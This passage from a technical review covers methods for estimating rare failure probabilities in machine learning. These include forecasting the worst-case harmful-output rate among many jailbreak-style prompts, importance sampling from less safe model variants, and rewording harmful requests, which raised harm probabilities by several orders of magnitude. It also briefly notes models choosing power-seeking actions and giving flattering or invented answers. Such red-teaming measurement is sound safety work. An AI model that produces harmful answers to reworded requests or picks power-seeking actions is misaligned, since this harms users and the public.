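3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
4. To forecast the highest score among n prompts, set S = 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
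5. Convert back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The original paper gives the formula in step 4 with the wrong sign on b. The straight line follows from extreme-value theory if the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the three possible limiting types.

Suppose that 1% of 1,000 test prompts have a p(x) of at least 10⁻⁶, and that the highest value is 10⁻⁴. A line through these two points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.5. The forecast is easier to see in powers of ten. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4 as n grows from 100 to 1,000, and the straight line implies that every further tenfold increase multiplies it by the same two-thirds:

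| Number of prompts | Exponent | Highest p(x) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The forecast is that the worst of a million prompts would produce a failure in about 6.7% of attempts. If the highest measured value had been 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be 1.3%, so a threefold change in one measurement changes the forecast about fivefold.

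### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with prompts that asked for harmful information about 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they generated 100,000 prompts and used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts covered up to 900 times as many prompts as they were based on.

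The tail method's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. The tail method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The tail method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

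Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of prompts with p(x) above a threshold and the chance of at least one failure when every prompt runs once. That chance could be high even when no single prompt had a large p(x). The average error for the share was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. For the chance of at least one failure, it was 1.3 orders of magnitude with 1,000 test prompts, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

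Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, or of a keyword within it, which takes only one model run per prompt. This probability understates the risk because the model could give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs per prompt and checked whether each contained a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and in 75% of cases they correctly predicted whether the highest p(x) would exceed one half.

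They also tested whether developers' system prompts could lead a model to choose harmful actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. The average absolute error in estimating the highest probability of a harmful choice was 0.05. When no test prompt had produced a probability as high as one half, the error was 0.14, not much better than the simpler method's 0.18.

The forecast can be wrong for several reasons. The line is fitted to only ten points, and the test set may be too small to reach the part of the tail that is straight. The distribution of prompts may also change, especially if attackers learn from failed attempts. And since a is negative, the formula always approaches p = 1 as n grows. If no prompt can push p(x) above 1%, the forecast will eventually be far too high.

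Measuring p(x) by repeated sampling introduces another error. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have p(x) = 1% and the assessor draws 100 outputs from each. By chance, the highest count will probably be five or six failures, so that prompt will appear to have p(x) = 5% or 6%. The line is then extrapolated from differences between prompts that don't exist. Drawing fresh outputs for the ten prompts with the highest counts before fitting would reveal the problem.

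### Sampling from a less safe model

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measure p(x) for one prompt at a time. They first drew 10,000 outputs for each of 313 harmful requests from five safety-trained models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random outputs per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

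Another language model judged which outputs were harmful, and its mistakes matter more as the number of outputs per request grows. If the judge wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000, and each request gets 10,000 outputs, about 63% of completely safe requests will appear to have a harmful answer.

To reduce the number of outputs needed, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw k outputs y₁, …, y_k from a variant of the model that is more willing to give harmful answers, then estimate

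p(x) ≈ (1/k) Σ h(y_i) · p_original(y_i | x) / p_variant(y_i | x).

Here h is 1 if the judge considers the output harmful and 0 otherwise, and the ratio is the usual importance weight.

The variant must stay close to the original because the ratio is a product with one factor per token. If the squared factor averages 1.05 at every token, the squared weight averages about 17,000 after 200 tokens. Widened noise causes the same weight degeneracy in images. Angell and colleagues limit the degeneracy by blending the two models' token probabilities and by letting the original model finish answers that the variant began. If only the first 20 tokens come from the variant in this example, the squared weight averages 2.7. The researchers choose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests.

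The estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 outputs were enough to estimate probabilities around 10⁻⁴. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, and the rarer these were, the fewer outputs it needed relative to plain sampling.

The reference estimates are too imprecise to confirm accuracy for rare failures. If 10 of 10,000 outputs fail, p(x) could plausibly be anywhere from 0.048% to 0.18%, and if p(x) is 10⁻⁴, only one failure is expected in a sample of that size. Angell and colleagues also excluded requests with no failures in the reference sample. About one in ten requests with p(x) = 10⁻⁵ would have a failure in that sample and be kept, and their reference estimates would be at least ten times too high.

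### Rewording the request

Angell and colleagues then had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. The table compares some original requests with their most harmful rewording:

| Model | Original request | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
| --- | --- | --- |
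| Phi-4 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.45 |

The high values are easy to check by plain sampling, which confirmed that the most harmful rewordings produce harmful answers within a few attempts. The low values are impractical to check this way, because measuring a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹² to within 10% would take 2 × 10¹³ outputs. An estimate could be far too low if the variant seldom produces the kind of harmful answer that the original model would give.

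A low p(x) for one wording is thus poor evidence that a request is safe. Angell and colleagues use many wordings to predict the highest p(x) among n new ones. If a share F of the tested wordings have p(x) below a threshold, the chance that at least one of the n new wordings will reach it is 1 − Fⁿ. With F = 99% and n = 100, this is 63%. They estimated F from 30% of the rewordings, and the predictions closely matched the other 70%. The random split probably put rewordings of the same request in both groups, so the test provides less evidence about new requests.

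The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason at length before answering.

### Rewriting the end of an output

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use a Markov chain that needs no second model. Each step cuts the current output at a random point, lets the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result. The chain samples from

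q(y) ∝ p(y)·exp(−λφ(y)),

where p(y) is the probability of output y and φ(y) is a score. A negative λ favours high scores. The model itself writes the new ending, so its probabilities cancel in the Metropolis–Hastings rule. For outputs of equal length, the acceptance probability is exp(−λ(φ_new − φ_old)), or 1 if that is smaller. With λ = −1, a new ending that lowers the score by 2 has a 13.5% chance of acceptance.

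Dorman and colleagues tested this on TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, using 100-token continuations of one fixed prompt. The score was a readability index, so the rare event was a story very hard to read. They increased λ in ten steps, then combined the samples from all values of λ, weighting each sample according to the whole mixture.

The method measured densities several orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling did, using about the same number of generated tokens (400 million). Some estimates had not converged, and doubling the chain length changed a few in the tails by nearly their full value, so Dorman and colleagues trust only the order of magnitude there. The rare outputs were often a few letters repeated dozens of times, and the model assigned some of these a high probability.

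This version of the method needs only outputs, so an assessor could apply it to a commercial model that can continue a partial answer. But the score has to rise gradually towards failure, as readability does. A harm judge that returns 0 for almost every output cannot guide the chain towards failure.

### Steering outputs as they form

*Twisted sequential Monte Carlo* intervenes while outputs are still incomplete. It generates many outputs in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops others as they grow, and uses weights to correct for this selection. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) trains *twist functions* to predict from a partial output how well the finished one is likely to score.

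The twist functions must be trained on outputs that reach the target, and few outputs do when failures are rare. *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* describes this problem and addresses it by repeatedly adjusting the base model towards the target outputs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) also adapts its sampling distribution in phases, switching phases once the event has become frequent enough.

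*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) shows that twisted sampling can be unstable. For one story prompt, plain sampling gave a reference probability of 9.06 × 10⁻⁵. The twisted sampler's estimates averaged 1.54 × 10⁻⁴ with a spread of 5.23 × 10⁻⁴, and 7.5% of its runs returned zero. The paper's own method samples only from the unmodified model.

Multilevel splitting can also search over prompts and outputs together. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) does this for models that an assessor can only query. It starts from a reference distribution of prompts and raises a severity threshold in stages, as the splitting methods for images do. The stages also produce sets of prompts and responses for an engineer to read, ranging from mildly worrying to outright failures.

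## Checking an estimate

An estimated failure probability can be wrong for three reasons. The calculation may give the wrong answer for the assumed perturbation distribution, that distribution may not match the disturbances that occur in use, or the stated failure may not be the event that causes harm. Checking the calculation first makes sense because it requires only a computer. If the calculation hasn't been checked and field records later disagree with the estimate, nobody can tell whether the error is in the calculation or the distribution.

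### Problems with known answers

Before running an estimator on the real model, the assessor should try it on a function with the same number of inputs and a failure probability P that can be calculated exactly. A linear function with its boundary at δ/σ = 3.09, 4.75 or 6.00 has a P of 10⁻³, 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. Adding a second boundary at the same distance on the opposite side doubles P, so an estimator that still returns the old value has missed one of the boundaries. To test the estimator on a curved boundary, the assessor can use a sphere, for which the noncentral chi-squared distribution gives the exact P under Gaussian noise. Han and colleagues ran the linear check and found both of their estimators accurate at every noise level.

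The formula needs checking too. The Gaussian density printed in Scher and Trügler's appendix, where they solve two cases exactly, is missing a factor of π in the denominator. Their final formulas are correct, but a program that integrated the printed density would compute a robustness of about 3.14 for a safe input, instead of 1.

These test functions take very little computation, so the assessor can repeat the whole estimate 200 times and count how often the stated 95% interval contains the true P. The expected count is 190, with a standard deviation of about 3. If the count is 183 or lower, the intervals are probably too narrow.

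When the true answer is unknown, repeating an estimate shows only how much it varies. Scher and Trügler's 20 runs, with correlations above 0.999, tested only this variation. A program that used 0.8σ by mistake would almost certainly have passed the same test. Webb and colleagues repeated each splitting estimate 30 times and got error bars that were barely visible on the graphs, but the repeats could not reveal the bias from keeping too many samples at each level. More samples would not have revealed it either, since raising the number from 1,000 to 100,000 made no visible difference.

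### Plain sampling at higher noise

The next check uses the real model with stronger noise, where plain sampling is practical. If the boundary is flat and 5σ away, doubling σ raises P from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.6%, so 10,000 draws produce about 62 failures. The assessor runs the faster method at the same noise level and compares the two answers. Repeating this with noise of 1.5σ and 1.25σ brings the comparison closer to the real noise level, although plain sampling at 1.25σ takes about three million draws for a relative error of 10%.

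It helps to convert each estimate P into an effective distance, −σΦ⁻¹(P). This distance is the same at every noise level σ if the boundary is flat, and should change gradually with σ if the boundary is curved. A sudden jump suggests that the method has started to miss failures or that a different failure region has become the most important.

An estimation method can be accurate at high noise and still be wrong at the real noise level. Suppose a model has a flat failure boundary at 6σ and, in another direction, a slit-shaped failure region that starts at 4σ and is only 0.004σ wide. The slit accounts for 98% of failures at the real noise level but only about 1% at twice the noise. A method that always misses the slit would therefore be almost exactly right in a test at twice the noise, but its estimate at the real noise level would be about 50 times too low.

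Text has no noise level to raise. For a language model, the assessor can instead test the method on similar but more common outputs.

### Planted failures

An assessor can find out whether a method misses failure regions by adding one of known probability to the real model. For Gaussian noise, pick a random direction w of length 1 and count a disturbance as a failure whenever w·ε ≥ 5σ, whatever the model predicts. The margin function becomes

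s′ = max( s, k(w·ε − 5σ) ).

The planted region has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so the estimate should rise by about that much. If the model's own P is about the same size, roughly half of the failures should come from the planted region. The constant k controls how hard the region is to find. With a large k, the planted term stays far below the model's own margin until the disturbance is almost at the region, so splitting may discard samples that are approaching it.

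Finding a single planted failure region is weak evidence that the method works. If it finds 20 out of 20 regions planted in random directions, the assessor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 14% of such regions. Real failure regions may be harder to find because of their shape, so planting some narrow ones is also worthwhile.

Formal verification supplies similar tests without planted violations, as it did for Webb and colleagues' collision detector. These tests check whether a method detects violations, but not whether its estimate is accurate. Plain sampling missed the violations of eight properties, so it shows only that P is probably below 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each.

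### A second method and bounds on the answer

Two methods may agree because they make the same mistake. If the assessor uses the same attack to find the centre for importance sampling and the design point for a first-order reliability estimate, both calculations will miss the same failure regions. Gradient-free splitting is a better check on importance sampling because it searches differently. When the two disagree, the lower estimate is more suspect, since both methods usually go wrong by missing failures.

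Proved upper and lower bounds can reveal errors that two methods share, because any estimate outside the bounds must be wrong. For small networks, branch-and-bound verifiers can supply both bounds. Webb and colleagues made a similar comparison on 50 MNIST images. A verifier proved that some images had no failure within a given radius, which gave a lower bound on the share of safe images. Splitting found failures for others, which gave an upper bound. At radii of 0.2 and 0.3 the verifier ran out of memory, so only the upper bound was available.

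Wide bounds do little to confirm an estimate. Bousquet suggests that an upper bound should ideally be less than ten times the order of magnitude of P. He also argues that certification needs a guarantee that holds for the number of model runs actually made. Many surrogate methods come only with a proof that the estimate approaches P as the number of runs goes to infinity, which is little help when each run is slow.

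### How rare a failure published tests could check

A validation can confirm an estimate only where its reference estimate is precise. With n plain draws, the reference has a relative error of 10% at P = 100/n and expects a single failure at P = 1/n. Applying this to the studies described so far gives very different limits:

| Validation | Draws in the reference | Smallest P measured to 10% | P with one expected failure |
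| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and Trügler | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Han and colleagues | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Angell and colleagues | 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁴ |
| Schweimer and Scher | 10⁶ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Webb and colleagues, DenseNet | 5 × 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Wu and Hilton | 4.3 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Webb and colleagues, MNIST and CIFAR-10 | 5 × 10⁹ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Webb and colleagues, collision detector | 10¹⁰ | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ |

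Han and colleagues call their 10,000-draw reference the "gold standard", but it can't resolve failure rates much below 10⁻⁴. For an input with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴, there is a 37% chance that the draws would contain no failures. A small absolute error also means little in this range. In their results at low noise, even softmax confidence, which ignores the noise, was close to the reference because both were near 1 for most images. A test for rare failures should therefore compare estimates of P on a logarithmic scale, not estimates of robustness.

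Webb and colleagues were more careful when they measured how their settings affected accuracy. They used only properties with a P above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where 10¹⁰ draws give at least 3,000 failures. For rarer failures, the evidence that their method works is that it detects known violations and that its estimates fall smoothly as the noise shrinks.

### When the noise level is wrong

Once the calculation has passed these tests, the perturbation distribution is usually the largest source of error. Suppose the assessor's σ is 20% too low and the boundary appears to be 5σ away. The boundary is actually only 4 true standard deviations away. The estimate is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but the true P is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 110 times higher, which makes a sampling error of 10% negligible by comparison.

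For small errors, we can work out the effect by differentiating Φ(−δ/σ). Write a for δ/σ and φ for the standard normal density. Then

relative change in P ≈ [ a·φ(a)/Φ(−a) ] × relative change in σ.

The factor in brackets is about 10 at a = 3, 17 at a = 4 and 26 at a = 5. At a = 5, the assessor therefore has to know σ to within 0.4% to know P to within 10%, which takes about 34,000 measurements of Gaussian noise. If σ comes from a hundred measurements, running more disturbances through the model to reduce the sampling error below 10% is pointless.

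Repeating the estimate at the highest and lowest plausible σ shows this sensitivity. If σ is uncertain by 10% in either direction, the estimate of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ becomes a range from 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. If the low, middle and high values of σ are equally likely, the average P is 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is 3.5 times the middle estimate. The average is higher because P rises more when σ goes up than it falls when σ goes down.

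The estimate also depends on the shape of the distribution. The assessor should set aside some recorded disturbances when fitting the distribution, then compare them with fresh samples from it. The comparison should cover the directions that affect the prediction, not only the average pixel variance. One way to do this is to project each disturbance onto the gradient of the margin function.

Even a good match leaves the far tail unchecked. Suppose that one photograph in 10,000 is affected by an electrical glitch that triples σ. A set of 1,000 recordings has less than a 10% chance of including one. But for an input 5σ from a flat boundary, these glitches raise the overall P from 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.1 × 10⁻⁶, a factor of about 18. Maintenance logs and user complaints may be better evidence of such events than a small random sample.

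### Comparing predicted and recorded failures

The most direct test of the distribution is to use the model in the field and count its failures. If the estimate P is right, n uses should produce about nP failures. When nP is 9, the chance of seeing 15 or more failures is only 4% if the estimate is right, but 79% if the true rate is twice the estimate. Detecting a twofold underestimate therefore takes about 9/P uses, or 90 million if P is 10⁻⁷.

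Failures can be difficult to count because nobody in ordinary use has the undisturbed version of the photograph, so nobody can see that the prediction changed. The assessor needs a second, better sensor or a human check of a random sample of predictions. If the checks detect only a share r of failures, the expected number of detected failures is nPr. The assessor also has to make the estimate before seeing the field data, or they may adjust the distribution until the estimate matches the data.

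### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars have some of the most detailed public records of how often a machine learning system fails in use. The failure is a crash, and the disturbances include traffic, weather and other people's mistakes as well as sensor noise. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. It uses the formula for a run without failures, with miles in place of draws. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to do this. Measuring a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which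 about 96 deaths would be expected, and the same fleet would need 400 years.

Fleets have grown since then, and Waymo, a robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives the American death rate in 2024 as 1.20 per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 250 million miles. But Waymo's published comparison combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not show how the death rates compare. The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, while Waymo's miles come from five areas and probably many versions of the software.

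The company compares its crashes with the number human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas. The published reductions imply these counts:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

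The injury crash rate is based on 183 crashes and has a relative error of about 7%. The serious crash rate is much less precise because it is based on only three. Its 95% interval runs from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, although even the upper end is well below the human benchmark of 0.21.

The benchmark is uncertain too. Police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo raises the human injury rate. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The company acknowledges that under-reporting may vary from place to place, and that it has no simple way to put a confidence interval on the adjustment.

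An outside study supports the direction of the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety read the crash reports and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. The company's figure is 82%, and the two differ at least partly because they cover different kinds of crashes.

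The setting can also change while the data accumulate. Scanlon and colleagues report that one company's test cars in San Francisco first drove in areas with a lower crash risk than the county average. After the commercial launch, the human benchmark for the areas where they drove was more than 30% above that average. An unchanged car would probably have crashed more often because the streets were different. A model's failure rate can rise in the same way when its users change.

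Outsiders cannot do these calculations for most other operators. American companies must report crashes involving automated driving, but most do not disclose their mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that such reports are useful for noticing problems, but that comparing safety also requires a measure of the opportunities for a crash, such as mileage.

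### Simulated crash rates

The driving record shows how these cars compare with human drivers. To test an estimator, we also need its prediction for the same software on the same roads, and driving records with matching predictions are hard to find.

*TeraSim* (2025) simulates traffic to estimate crash rates. In about 6,000 test episodes, the planning module of Autoware, an open driving system, crashed 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile, over 2,000 times the human average. Checking that figure would require an on-road crash rate for the same software. The simulator gave the planner the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights, so the rate excludes crashes caused by errors from cameras and other sensors.

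A simulator has to reproduce rare events at the right frequency, and Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, call this a long-standing problem. They blame the high dimension of driving environments and the scarcity of dangerous events in the data. One remedy is to adjust the simulator until it matches crash statistics. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) does this in three steps:

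1. Estimate how much each kind of human error, such as running a red light, contributes to each type of crash.
2. Choose new probabilities for the errors so that the total difference between simulated and real crash frequencies is as small as possible.
3. Run the simulator again and repeat, because the frequencies respond to the error probabilities in a roughly linear way only over small changes.

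This adjustment should make the simulated traffic more realistic, but a match between simulated and real crash types is then weak evidence that the simulator is accurate. A fair test needs data that wasn't used in the adjustment, such as crashes from another city or a later year.

Reconstructed crashes allow a more limited comparison. Waymo simulated past fatal crashes with its software in place of the human drivers. When its car had to respond to another driver's mistake, the software prevented 82% of the collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The road record is similar, with injury crashes at intersections 96% below the human benchmark but front-to-rear injury crashes only 48% below it. The simulation therefore correctly showed a type of crash that the software has trouble preventing, although it did not give a rate per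 mile.

Two similar numbers don't necessarily support each other. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, found that the same company's software removed 93% of the serious injury risk in 16 simulated conflicts, compared with 84% for a reference model of a human driver. The 93% is close to the 95% reduction in serious crashes on the road, but this could easily be a coincidence, because the simulation starts with the dangerous situation already under way, whereas the road figure also reflects how often the car gets into one.

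### Synthetic and natural corruptions

An assessor who can't collect field failures may test the model on artificial fog or snow and hope that the results hold for real conditions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tests whether they do for semantic segmentation, which means labelling every pixel in an image. It compares many models' performance under a standard set of artificial corruptions, at severity 3 of 5, with their results on ACDC, a set of driving photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

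Models' scores on the artificial corruptions correlated strongly with their scores on the real photographs. The correlation was even stronger when the artificial score came from the worst corruption instead of the average. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a larger benchmark that includes the same comparison, also reports a strong correlation between scores on artificial snow and on ACDC. Both papers conclude that researchers don't need to collect photographs in bad weather, because artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute.

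This conclusion is reasonable for choosing between models but too strong for estimating a failure probability. Suppose three models fail on 10%, 20% and 30% of artificially foggy images and on 1%, 2% and 3% of naturally foggy ones. The two sets of failure rates are perfectly correlated, but estimates based on the artificial images are ten times too high. Part of the correlation may come from general quality, since a better model usually does better in any weather. To separate general quality from robustness to fog, the assessor can compare how much performance each model loses relative to its own score on clear images.

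A small sample of real images can show how far a failure rate measured on artificial images is from the real one. If a model fails on 8% of artificially foggy images and on 12 of 400 real ones, the real failure rate is about 3%, with a 95% interval from roughly 1.6% to 5.2%. The artificial images can still help identify which scenes cause failures. A sample of 400 photographs is too small to measure failures as rare as one in a million, and nobody has shown that a correlation between common failures on artificial and real images holds for failures that rare.

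### Whether the stated failure captures the harm

A correct estimate under the correct distribution can still leave out what people care about. The assessor can start by listing the possible harms and the model failures that lead to each. At Graz airport, for example, a prediction that wrongly changes from poor visibility to good may do more harm than the opposite mistake, but Scher and Trügler's P counts both equally. Estimating the two directions separately would fix this.

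When failures differ in severity, the total failure probability can hide the ones that matter most. Suppose a minor mistake has a probability of 10⁻³ and a severity of 1, while a dangerous one has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and a severity of 10,000. The dangerous mistake makes up only 0.1% of all failures but contributes ten times as much expected harm. Driving data have the same problem. In 41% of the reported collisions between Waymo cars and other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour, so the company bases its main comparisons on injuries and airbag deployments.

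Harm may also depend on several predictions in a row. Suppose a car brakes too late only if its camera system misses a pedestrian in ten consecutive frames, and the probability of a miss is 1% in each frame. If the noise is independent between frames, the probability of ten misses in a row is 10⁻²⁰. If dirt on the lens affects every frame equally, it could be as high as 1%. The assessor should therefore sample disturbances for the whole sequence and count late braking as the failure.

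The next step is to split the results by who suffers the harm. The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, argues that overall failure rates miss concentrated problems that matter for public acceptance. One is risk transfer, where total harm falls but some people face more of it. If a fleet cut injuries from 100 to 50 but pedestrian injuries rose from 10 to 20, the total would hide the increase. The Waymo data show no such transfer for the groups they cover. Injury crashes were below the benchmark by 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

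Koopman's other examples, negligent driving and behaviour that erodes trust, may never appear in crash data. Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, reports that robotaxis blocked traffic or ignored police directions in 25% of the incidents that Austin, Texas, logged between July 2023 and June 2026. A release rule based only on crashes would therefore leave out a large part of what the city records. The 25% is a share of logged incidents, not a rate per mile, so it can't show how common the behaviour is.

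Reading incident reports is therefore a useful final check. For each report, the assessor asks whether the stated failure definition would have counted the incident as a failure. If many harmful incidents fall outside the definition, the assessor needs a new definition and a new estimate, because reducing the standard error of the old estimate would not help.

### What to disclose

Scanlon and colleagues ask driving companies to publish mileage, the conditions that affect crash risk, and clear definitions of each outcome. They also want companies to justify the period each report covers, since a company could otherwise stop counting at a flattering moment, and to give independent researchers access to the data. Most of these requests apply equally well to an estimated failure probability. A report of one should include:

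- **Model and failure:** the model version, any preprocessing, the exact failure definition, and known harms that the definition leaves out.
- **Inputs:** how many inputs the assessor tested, how they were chosen, and whether the average excludes any, such as images the model misclassifies without noise.
- **Perturbation distribution:** the formula or code, the measurements behind it, and the result of comparing it with disturbances that played no part in fitting it.
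- **Calculation:** the method and its settings, the number of model runs, and the results of all repeated runs, including those that returned zero.
- **Range of validation:** the smallest P at which the method agreed with plain sampling on this model, and the results of tests with known answers and planted failures.
- **Field record:** the number of uses, the predicted and recorded failures, the estimated share of failures that the records miss, and the reporting period.

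The report should state the sampling error separately from the uncertainty in the distribution. For the photograph 5σ from a flat boundary, it could give P as 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a 95% sampling interval from 2.4 to 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ if the noise model is exactly right, and add that a 10% uncertainty in σ widens the range to between 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. If the release limit is 10⁻⁶, the model would appear to pass easily on the sampling interval alone, but the wider range includes the limit, so the assessor has to measure the noise more accurately before deciding.
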